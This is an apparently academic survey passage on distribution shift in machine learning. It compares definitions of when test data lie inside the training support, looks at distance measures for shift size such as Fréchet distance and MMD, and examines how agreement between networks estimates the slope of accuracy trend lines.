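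Whether a neural network's output becomes constant far from the data depends on the network's design. A network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Any straight path away from the data eventually stays on one piece. In regression, the output then usually keeps rising or falling linearly. In classification, the class whose score grows fastest eventually has the highest score, so the predicted class becomes constant along each path, but it can differ between paths and between networks. These predictions are compatible with either scattered accuracies or a flat line.

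A more specific argument applies to tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a labelled table together with new, unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier analysis of a single attention layer. The layer represents a new row as a weighted average of the labelled rows, giving larger weights to rows that resemble it. If the new row is far from all the labelled rows, the weights become nearly equal, and the representation approaches the average of the whole table. All distant rows therefore have nearly the same representation, and so nearly the same prediction.

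Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two deployed models with many layers, TabPFN and TabICL, by replacing more and more of a test batch with shifted examples. On Covertype, a forest-cover dataset that they split by elevation, the spread of the representations shrank by a factor of 2.1 in TabPFN and 1.5 in TabICL. On Waterbirds, where the shift is milder and changes how birds and backgrounds are combined, the spread shrank by factors of about 1.2 and 1.1. This shrinkage is in the direction the argument implies, but the collapse is partial even on Covertype, and the researchers measured internal representations rather than predicted labels.

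The accuracies on Covertype at least fit the idea. TabPFN scored 90.4% in distribution and 6.9% under the shift. A variant trained to expect gradual drift scored 77.7% and 10.6%. TabPFN's lead of nearly 13 points in distribution gave it no advantage under the shift, though two models are too few to establish a slope.

*TabularMath* (2026) has results for more than two points on the line, and the slope between them is not constant. The paper tests whether models can work out exact numerical answers from tables that follow a fixed calculation. With more training rows, TabPFN v2.5's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 39.5% and then to 62.0% on randomly held-out rows. On rows that required extrapolation, it rose from 3.0% to 7.8% and then to 8.2%. On the probit scale, the slope is about 0.6 for the first step and 0.05 for the second, so the line is nearly flat only at the upper end.

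At the middle table size, the model's extrapolated answers were rarely exactly right but followed the true values fairly well, with a median R² of 0.76, so constant predictions do not explain this flattening. Always answering with the largest value seen in training gave an R² of −1.67, and the older TabPFN v2 came much closer to that baseline, at −1.34. For these tables, whether the newer model's line looks flat depends partly on whether one counts exact answers or measures how close the answers are.

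## What it means for test data to lie inside the training support

Ordering shifts by support, as Premise 1 proposes, requires a way to tell whether test inputs lie inside the region that the training data cover. Researchers have defined that region by the inputs the training distribution can produce, by the convex hull of the training points, by the density of training data near the test input, and by coverage in a learned feature space. These definitions often disagree. Four examples, all involving photographs, help to compare them:

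- The training set is 90% daytime and 10% night photographs, and the test set reverses the proportions.
- Every training photograph is sharp, and the test photographs are slightly blurred.
- The training set shows a chair turned to 0° and to 40°, and the test set shows it at 20°.
- The training set is the same, and the test set shows the chair at 90°.

### Strict support

An input x belongs to the support of the training distribution p if every neighbourhood of x, however small, has positive probability under p. If q is the shifted distribution, the strictest requirement is

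supp(q) ⊆ supp(p).

*Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Maddix and colleagues, 2020) calls a task interpolation when the test data lie inside the training support and extrapolation when they don't. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that many methods for adapting a model to a new distribution assume the test data lie inside the training support.

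Containment fails even if only 5% of the test photographs show something the training distribution cannot produce. The share of test inputs outside the support is therefore more informative than whether containment holds.

Whether test data lie inside the training support also depends on which variables one examines. Wang and colleagues trained networks to forecast simulated systems, including a model of competing species. They trained on carrying capacities (the population each species could reach alone) of 0 to 250 and tested on 250 to 300, but normalized the series so that training and test values covered the same range. The test therefore required interpolation in the data but extrapolation in the parameters. Whole sequences can still differ from those in training when their individual values cover the same range, and one recurrent network's error rose from 0.050 to 0.215.

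A finite sample cannot show whether strict containment holds. Suppose a training set of one million photographs contains no snow. Snow may still be in the training support, because a sample of that size would miss it 37% of the time if its probability were one in a million. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a general version of this problem. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can use samples from one distribution, however many it draws, to reliably recognize inputs from another whose support does not overlap with the first. This is because infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with any finite sample. The task becomes learnable if a gap of known minimum width separates the supports, or if one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density, but neither condition can be confirmed from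 the sample.

A more basic objection to using strict support in the hypothesis is that training distributions with different supports can produce exactly the same training set. For example, a distribution with no snow and one where a millionth of the inputs contain snow can both produce a training set without snow. The same training procedures then produce the same models, with the same slope on any given pair of test sets, even though a snowy test set is inside the support of only the second distribution. For a given group of models, the data they were trained on matters, not the rare inputs that the distribution could have produced.

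### The convex hull in high dimensions

The convex hull avoids this problem because one can compute it from the training points. It is the set of all their weighted averages:

Hull(x₁, …, x_N) = { Σ wᵢxᵢ : wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 }.

The convex hull of points on a line is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and in a plane it is the polygon enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction inside or on the boundary of the training data's hull, and argue that it almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

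Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about eleven trillion points. A small colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so d = 3,072. Real images do not fill a ball uniformly, so they also checked image datasets, and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they used more pixels.

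Images might still lie on a curved surface of low dimension, called a manifold. Balestriero and colleagues show that this alone does not help. When they sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. For example, the rotating chair's angle is a single number, and 20° lies between 0° and 40°, but averaging the pixels of the two training images produces a double exposure rather than a chair at 20°.

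This result makes the pixel hull useless for ordering shifts. A second test set drawn from the training distribution gives a trend line with slope 1, yet nearly all of its images lie outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted that, under the hull definition, data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even without a shift. If ordinary test data count as extrapolation, Premise 3 is false.

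The hull can also contain inputs that are unlike any training example, such as the average of a cat photograph and a car photograph from the training set. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of environmental exposures, notes that regions inside the hull may contain little or no data. A blurred photograph is a weighted average of slightly shifted copies of the sharp one. If a training set includes a photograph and its shifted copies, the blurred version is therefore inside the hull (apart from effects at the edges), while a new sharp photograph is almost certainly outside it.

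### The reply from lower-dimensional spaces

One reply is that pixels are the wrong coordinates. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits François Chollet with suggesting that the relevant interpolation often happens on a latent manifold, a low-dimensional space of the factors that generate the images. In the chair example, the coordinate would be the angle.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated a version of this reply. They randomly selected some of the 512 features that a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet computes for each image. The share of ImageNet test images inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also reports test images outside the hull in the 64-dimensional layer just before a network's output.

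In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answers that a layer with many units can still represent a space with few dimensions. He trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, each with a final hidden layer of 128 units. He then trained an autoencoder to compress those 128 values into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When he passed the reconstructed values to the original classifier, four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve its accuracy. In that compressed space, almost all test images were inside the training hull.

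The compression itself could create this result. Balestriero and colleagues took the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and flattened them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. The resulting maps wrongly showed many corners lying between others. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which two- or three-dimensional projections can make familiar samples look out of distribution. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern by showing that the discarded information was not needed for the classification. But with a bottleneck of 16 dimensions, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so the answer still depends on the chosen number of dimensions.

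His more useful result comes from those 16-dimensional spaces, where he could compare images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether the network classified a test image correctly. Images far from any training image were more error-prone even inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly if a training image was close. Some of the distance measures did not show this pattern for the simplest group of networks on CIFAR-10, which also performed poorly. But the results mostly favour a definition based on nearby data.

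### Density near the test point

A density definition counts a test input x as inside the training region if

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x − xᵢ) ≥ ε.

Here K_h is a kernel, a bump of width h centred on each of the n training points, and p̂ is the estimated training density. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* similarly describes interpolation as prediction where the density of training data is sufficiently high, but doesn't fix a threshold.

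An input outside the hull of the training data can be better covered, by density, than one inside it. For example, a chair at 45° is outside the range of training angles but only 5° from a training image, while a chair at 20° is inside the range but 20° from the nearest one.

Whether a test point counts as inside the support can depend on the choice of h and ε. The chair at 20° is in an empty gap when h is 2° but well covered when h is 20°. Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees multiplies every density by about 57, so a threshold ε is meaningful only for a given choice of coordinates.

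In high dimensions, density is also a poor guide to what is typical. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Similarly, blurring a photograph tends to raise its density under a Gaussian fitted to sharp photographs, because blurring moves the fine detail closer to its average. By this measure, the blurred photograph would seem better covered than the original, even if no training photograph were blurred.

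### Coverage in a learned feature space

A network's features offer fewer and more relevant dimensions than pixels. If φ(x) is the list of features that a network computes from x, one measure of coverage is the number of training examples within a chosen distance r:

coverage(x) = number of i with ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ r.

A smoother version of this test uses a kernel density in the same space. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, project learned features onto a two-dimensional map and count a test material as covered if the estimated training density at its position is at least 0.001. They call a test set "statistically" out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, and "representationally" out of distribution if the test data fall outside the training region of the feature space.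 Many of their test sets, built by withholding a chemical element or crystal type, are out of distribution only in the statistical sense. Average error tends to fall as density rises, but density is only loosely related to error for individual materials.

The next table applies the definitions to the four examples. Its third row uses the hull of three known factors (time of day, amount of blur and angle) instead of pixels.

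| Definition | Changed day–night mix | Slight blur | Chair at 20° | Chair at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict support | Inside | Outside, if the training process cannot produce blur | Outside, if only 0° and 40° can occur | Outside |
| Hull in pixels | Almost all outside | Almost all outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hull of known factors | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Density of training data | Inside, if night photographs are dense enough | Usually inside | Depends on kernel width | Outside, unless the kernel is very wide |
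| Coverage in learned features | Inside, if night photographs have enough neighbours | Depends on how much the features use fine detail | Depends on how the features change with angle | Outside, unless the features ignore orientation |

The definitions other than the pixel hull mostly agree on the changed mix and the chair at 90°. They disagree on blur and the chair at 20°, where a researcher would most need a definition to decide whether a shift requires extrapolation.

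### Separating the shared part of a shift

Most real shifts combine familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so some researchers measure the two parts separately. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, do this for features z that do not determine the label, such as colour or background. They divide the values of z into a set S, where at least one of the two densities p(z) and q(z) is zero, and a set T, where both are positive. Then

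diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift measures the part that the distributions do not share, and correlation shift measures how much the relation between features and labels changes in the shared part. Both range from 0 to 1.

Diversity shift can be above zero even when all the test data lie inside the training support. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes it as test data from an input region unseen in training, but the formula also counts training data from regions absent from the test set. For example, if training photographs are half day and half night and the test set is all day, diversity shift is 0.25. Both measures can also be zero under a large covariate shift. They are zero for the reversal from 90% day to 90% night, because both kinds of photograph occur in both sets and the labels keep their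 meaning.

The estimates also depend on the network that supplies the features. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, extract eight features, and assign to S any point where either estimated density is below 10⁻¹². Their estimates are 0.01 for ImageNet-V2, 0.17 for OfficeHome, 0.81 for PACS and 0.92 for Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The gap between OfficeHome and PACS is surprising because both mix photographs with artwork. For Camelyon17 the estimate is 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with a standard error of 0.80. Four networks gave 0.66, 0.81, 1.30 and 2.68 for the same part of one PACS split.

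Features trained to separate two datasets will emphasize any consistent difference between them, including one that hardly affects the task. When Ye and colleagues trained on red and green digits and tested on blue ones, diversity shift was 0.93, though the shapes of the digits had not changed. They caution that the size of either shift does not measure how hard it is to generalize.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead divide a model's loss of accuracy. They construct a shared distribution s that is large only where both p and q are large:

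s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Write R_p(x) and R_q(x) for the model's average error on input x under the training and shifted labels, and E_p, E_q and E_s for averages over inputs drawn from p, q and s. The rise in error is then the sum of

- E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p], from moving to the shared inputs;
- E_s[R_q − R_p], from changes in the labels of shared inputs;
- E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q], from moving on to inputs that are rare or absent in training.

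The middle term is zero under pure covariate shift. Cai and colleagues estimate the other terms by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and giving more weight to the inputs that are hard to classify.

The researchers tested the method on models that predict employment from census data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had an error rate 17.4 percentage points higher on the general population, and the last term accounted for 17.2 of those points. When young people were merely over-represented in training, the error rate rose by about 7.5 points, with 5.2 from the last term and 2.0 from the first. In that case, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Reweighting can't add people who are missing from the training data, so in the first case the researchers had to add examples from all ages, which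 raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The decomposition still does not separate test inputs inside the training support from those outside it, because its last term combines inputs that are rare in training with inputs that are absent. In the reversed day–night mix, the shared distribution is half day and half night. If a model errs on 5% of day photographs and 20% of night ones, its error is 6.5% in training conditions, 12.5% on the shared distribution and 18.5% on the test set. Half of the rise falls in the last term, even though the training data include both kinds of photograph. If the training and test distributions share no inputs, the shared distribution s does not exist and the decomposition is invalid.

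### When the tested model supplies the features

Coverage in a learned feature space depends on which network supplies the features. A network that ignores orientation gives the chair nearly the same features at 90° as at 0°, so the test image is covered. For a network that encodes orientation, the same image may be far from all training data. If a network computes the same features for every input, every test image is covered, but the features can't be used to tell objects apart.

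Cai and colleagues found this trade-off in satellite images when they compared a conventionally trained network with one trained using DANN, a method that makes the features of training and test images hard to tell apart. With DANN, the accuracy loss attributed to feature shift fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss attributed to changed labels rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total loss was still about seven points. DANN had made the features overlap, but the same features no longer implied the same labels. This can happen even under pure covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays fixed. If φ gives similar features to images with different labels, and the shift changes how common those images are, then p(y|φ(x)) changes.

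This dependence is a particular problem for trend lines, because if coverage is measured in each model's own features, a single shift can be interpolation for some models and extrapolation for others. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the training data separated correct from incorrect answers more sharply in better networks. Coverage measured this way therefore partly reflects how good the model is, which can make the comparison circular.

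A fairer test would use one feature extractor, chosen in advance, for all the models. One could then order shifts by the share of test inputs with few training neighbours, which makes Premise 1 a claim about degrees of coverage instead of a strict boundary. The order would still depend on the extractor, because with one that is insensitive to blur, blurred photographs would count as covered even if the tested models failed on them. Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore stronger if the order of the shifts stays the same under several extractors and thresholds.

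## Measuring the size of a shift

Coverage describes individual test inputs, whereas Premise 4 is about whole datasets. Under this premise, a distance between the training data and the shifted data should predict the slope of the trend line. Researchers can compute such distances from unlabelled inputs in several ways, but they have mostly tested them by predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data rather than the slope.

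### Comparing means and covariances

To compute the Fréchet distance, a researcher passes both datasets through a trained network and records its features, usually the activations of the layer just before the output. Each dataset then has a mean feature vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the distance is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the features are uncorrelated, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. Suppose two features have means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 in training. In the test data, the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second is unchanged. The distance is then 1² + (2 − 1)² = 2. As *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes, the formula assumes Gaussian data. For other data, it misses any difference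 that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used this distance to estimate accuracy without labels. They made 1,600 test sets from labelled photographs by replacing the backgrounds and applying random combinations of transformations such as rotation and colour changes. They made another 3,000 from handwritten digits. For both tasks, the classifier's accuracy fell as the Fréchet distance from the training data grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

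They then fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. The line predicted 83.9% for the Pascal dataset, where the true accuracy was 86.1%, and 79.8% for Caltech, where it was 93.4%. Caltech's photographs show prominent objects on simple backgrounds, so they are easy to classify but very unlike the training photographs. A neural network that also received the feature means and a summary of the covariances predicted 89.4% for Caltech. Information about how the features had changed therefore improved on the prediction made from distance alone.

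For Gaussian distributions, the Fréchet formula also gives the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) computed a normalized version of this distance using a network's batch-normalization layers. Many image classifiers have these layers, which rescale activations using means and variances recorded during training. They compared the recorded means and variances with those for corrupted images, and averaged the distance over all layers.

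Within a single type of corruption, a straight line fitted to this distance predicted accuracy to within about 1 to 2 percentage points. A line fitted on one corruption and applied to others in the same broad category, such as noise or blur, had an error of about 5 to 15 points. Accuracy also changed without any change in the distance. Replacing the recorded statistics with those of the corrupted images raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, although the images and the learned weights were the same.

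### Kernels and dataset classifiers

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares datasets through a kernel k(x, z), a function that is large when two inputs are similar. With x and x′ drawn from the training data and z and z′ from the test data,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)].

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if inputs from different datasets are, on average, as similar as inputs from the same dataset. With a suitable kernel, it is positive whenever the distributions differ, even if their means and covariances match.

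Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which dataset an input comes from. If its error rate is ε, a common measure of distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. A faint but consistent blur and a drastic change of style therefore both score 2 if the classifier detects them perfectly.

Guillory, Shankar et al. (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, compared these measures on 12 ImageNet networks. For each distance, they fitted a line relating it to the accuracy drop under some artificial corruptions, then used that line to predict the drop under other shifts. On new artificial corruptions, predictions from the Fréchet distance were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 33 points for assuming no drop.

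On natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, none of the distances did better than a baseline that predicts the network's accuracy will equal its average confidence. This baseline had an average error of 9.2 points. MMD came closest among the distances, with an error of about 10 points, while the dataset classifiers were not significantly better than assuming no drop in accuracy. The best predictor was the difference between average confidence on the original data and the shifted data, with an error of 5.0 points. A distance that tracks accuracy well for one kind of shift can therefore fail for another.

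### Distance to the nearest training examples

The measures so far compare whole distributions, so they can be large even when the training data include examples very similar to the test inputs. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on images altered by a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random extreme pixels), then tested them on images with impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images shrank, MMD grew steadily, but the error stayed low until that share was almost zero.

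They proposed the minimal sample distance instead. If f(t) is the average change in features that a transformation t produces, the distance between a set A of training augmentations and a corruption c is

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random instances of the corruption. A single similar augmentation is enough to make this small. The researchers trained a network with each of 512 combinations of augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6, while MMD correlated poorly with error. This measure is closer to the idea of support than the others, because it depends on whether the training data contain something similar, not on how often.

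Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, used the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image:

D = (1/M) Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the xᵢ are the M test images and the yⱼ the training images. They used an image generator to make training images from one region of its internal space, and test images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. The accuracy drop was roughly linear in D. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference to a ResNet-20's robustness, but training it on images from the whole space removed the drop. Support mattered more than sample size here, as the hypothesis would suggest, but the result concerns accuracy and not the trend line.

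In *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) compared numerical representations of texts from 12 datasets covering four tasks. They trained a language model on each dataset and tested it on that dataset and two others for the same task. Wasserstein distance was the most consistent guide to performance. It showed the expected relationship for 9 or 10 of the 12 training sets, depending on the type of correlation. Jensen–Shannon distance was the least reliable.

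This is weak evidence, because each correlation is based on three test sets and each distance on 20 texts per dataset. Models trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones also scored between 16% and 21% on some of the other review datasets, far below the 50% expected from guessing. That could happen if the datasets coded the two labels in opposite ways, and the drop would then have nothing to do with the distance between the texts.

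### From accuracy to slope

The next table lists the quantity each study compared with distance. It includes an experiment from *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) that found much less agreement between distance and accuracy.

| Study | Distance | Compared with | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Zheng | Fréchet | Accuracy level | One per task |
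| Schneider and colleagues | Wasserstein, on batch-normalization statistics | Accuracy level | ResNet-50, with and without adaptation |
| Mintun and colleagues | Minimal sample distance, MMD | Accuracy level (as error) | One design, 512 augmentation schemes |
| Xie and colleagues | Fréchet, MMD | Accuracy level | Three designs, analysed separately |
| Pokharel and Agrawal | Four measures of text similarity | Accuracy level (F1 score for one task) | One design, 12 training sets |
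| Guillory and colleagues | Fréchet, MMD, dataset classifier | Accuracy drop | 12 networks |
| Friedman and Chowers | Nearest neighbour | Accuracy drop | Several designs |

None of them related distance to the slope of the trend line, and no published study appears to have done so. Premise 4 therefore has no direct test. The "robustness slope" that Friedman and Chowers report is the accuracy that one model loses per unit of distance, not the slope of the trend line.

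Their quantity would reveal how the trend line changes if one compared it across models. Suppose model i has in-distribution accuracy Aᵢ and loses bᵢ points per unit of distance. At distance D, the raw slope between two models is

1 − D · (b₂ − b₁)/(A₂ − A₁).

The line flattens with distance only if the better model loses accuracy faster. Suppose two models have 90% and 95% in-distribution accuracy. If both lose 10 points per unit of distance D, their shifted accuracies differ by 5 points at every distance and the slope stays at 1. If the better one loses 12 points per unit instead, the gap shrinks to 3 points at D = 1 and 1 point at D = 2, so the slope falls to 0.6 and then 0.2. Distance and accuracy can be strongly correlated in either case.

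The available comparisons suggest that larger shifts make the line steeper. When Friedman and Chowers added random augmentations to training, every network they tested had higher in-distribution accuracy and lost less accuracy per unit of distance. The line between the two versions of a network therefore gets steeper with distance. But augmentation also widens the range of training images, so the two versions were not trained on the same data. Guillory and colleagues found an average drop on natural shifts of 24 points for ResNet-18 and 22 for the more accurate ResNet-152. On artificial corruptions, where the drops were larger, the figures were 37 and 32. The raw slope between these two networks is thus above 1 for both groups of shifts. All of these slopes are in percentages, so they could rise even if the probit slope stayed constant.

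In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, two covariate shifts can have the same Fréchet distance but produce very different slopes. Suppose one feature has class means of ±1, a second carries no signal, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two such shifts, with the Fréchet distance computed directly on the two features.

| | Training data | Shift A | Shift B |
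|---|---|---|---|
| Class means, signal feature | ±1 | ±0.25 | ±1.89 |
| Noise standard deviation, both features | 1 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| Overall standard deviation, signal feature | 1.41 | 0.56 | 2.33 |
| Fréchet distance from training data | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probit slope | 1 | 0.5 | 1.37 |

For shift A, the distance is (1.41 − 0.56)² + (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.98. The two shifts are equally large, but one halves the slope and the other raises it by more than a third. The Fréchet distance doesn't depend on whether a feature's spread shrinks or grows, but the slope does.

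### Large differences without harm

A more general objection to distances is that they include changes with no bearing on the label. Nguyen and colleagues make this precise in their 2026 analysis of tabular models. Let M be the set of inputs that a model gets wrong, and let p(M) and q(M) be the probabilities of drawing such an input before and after a covariate shift. If each input has one correct label, then

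accuracy drop = q(M) − p(M).

A shift can change all the inputs a model classifies correctly without affecting its accuracy. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of photographs, and the rest change from indoor scenes to outdoor scenes that it also classifies correctly, the distance between the two distributions may be large while accuracy stays at 90%.

They tested this on 14 datasets, using each measure to raise an alarm when a batch of test data looked shifted. In seven of the datasets, accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points or even rose. An MMD test still raised the alarm for every batch in five of those seven. In one of them, an income prediction dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Their own detector, which uses the model's internal features, did better overall but also gave many false alarms on some harmless shifts.

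In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) studied a retailer's table of 137.5 million rows. A test that compared the columns one at a time reported drift at every position in the data, whether or not there was any, because columns resembling identifiers dominated the result. An MMD test did much better, and its values had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of strong artificial drift the researchers added. They did not measure any model's accuracy, so this validates MMD as a measure of how much the data differ, but not of how much a model's accuracy suffers.

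Features from a network trained on the task already leave out much that is irrelevant to the label, and within one family of shifts, a larger difference usually means more errors. Deng and Zheng's results support this. But accuracy can differ widely between shifts of nearly the same measured size, even when both are corruptions of the same set of images. Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy was 61% on a test set with a Fréchet distance of 223.4 but 47% on one with a distance of 224.0. On two test sets with similarly close MMD values, its accuracy was 67% and 48%.

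Xie and colleagues got better predictions from a score that does not use the training data. It groups the test images by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are in feature space. Averaged over three networks, this score explained 97% of the variation in error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 87% for the Fréchet distance. In the Gaussian model, the slope also depends on how much the classes overlap, so a measure of class separation may predict the slope better than a distance between training and test data, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

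Even a perfect measure of harm would not be enough for Premise 4, because the raw slope between two models depends only on the inputs that only one of them gets right. If a shift replaces images that both get right with images that both get wrong, both accuracies fall by the same amount and the raw slope stays the same.

### The choice of features, and circular definitions

Like coverage, a distance depends on the network that supplies the features. Doubling all of a network's features and halving the weights applied to them leaves its predictions unchanged but quadruples the Fréchet distance. A distance of 223 in one network therefore cannot be compared with 223 in another. Rankings are safer to compare, but they can also differ between networks. Xie and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance, computed from each network's own features, explained 95% of the variation in error for ResNet-18,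 86% for ResNet-50 and 81% for a wider network.

The choice of network sometimes matters little: Mintun and colleagues got similar results for their measure with features from a different type of network.

Measuring the size of a shift by the drop in accuracy would avoid the choice of features, but it would make the test circular. If all trend lines have an intercept of 0 on the probit scale, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a shifted accuracy of 90% when the slope is 1, 74% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0. Among these lines, the flattest necessarily have the largest drops.

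The accuracy drop can still be useful as a control. Among shifts with similar average shifted accuracy, one could test whether the lines are flatter where more test inputs lie far from the training data. That comparison would not be circular and would reduce the risk of mistaking a floor near chance for flattening.

### Estimating the slope from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* also gives a way to estimate the slope itself without labels. It measures how often two neural networks give the same answer on in-distribution data and on shifted data, then plots each pair of networks as a point, with both axes on the probit scale. When accuracies lie close to a line, so do these agreement rates, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.

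| Shifted test data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new CIFAR-10 test set) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
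| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.738 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.263 |

For fog, the agreement line has an intercept of −0.239. A network with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 1.28, so its predicted probit under fog is 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 ≈ 0.88, or 81% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%. Across the datasets where both lines fit well, this method predicted error to within 2 percentage points on average.

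The slope for CIFAR-10.1 is lower than the slope of 1.04 between Recht and colleagues' weakest and strongest models, but the two sets of models differ. In the table, CIFAR-10.2, which people assembled to replicate the original benchmark, has about the same slope as artificial snow.

The method fails in several situations. The two slopes for CIFAR-10.2 are close, but the difference is statistically significant. For the wildlife photographs, the agreement line is much flatter than the accuracy line, although the poor fit of the agreement points (R² of 0.42) would have given a researcher reason not to trust the estimate. The slopes for Camelyon17 are nearly equal, but the points are so scattered that neither slope is very informative. The match is also specific to neural networks. Under fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their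 agreement lines are different.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, explain some of these failures. They study the Gaussian model with shifts that only rescale the signal and the noise. Under these shifts, every linear classifier lies exactly on an accuracy line with slope α/γ. Agreement also depends on the similarity ρ between two classifiers, which is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors after adjusting for the covariance of the noise.

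Two classifiers with chance accuracy (50%) illustrate the problem. They agree on a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of inputs, both before and after the shift. If ρ = 0, they agree on 50% of inputs, which puts the pair on the accuracy line whatever its slope. If ρ = 0.9, they agree on 86% of inputs in both datasets. An accuracy line with a slope of 0.2 would predict only 58% agreement under the shift, so the pair lies far above the line.

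Baek and colleagues modelled training by mixing the best possible classifier with random weights in different proportions. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, the similarities between these classifiers fall in the range where agreement and accuracy follow the same line. When a few directions contain most of the noise, the similarities vary widely, and agreement and accuracy may not follow the same line. They also proved that agreement must depart from the line by at least a certain amount, which grows as the accuracies depart further from it. In this model, agreement therefore should not look linear when accuracy is badly scattered. An earlier analysis of two-layer linear networks for regression had matched the slopes but not the intercepts, and the slopes are enough to estimate flattening.

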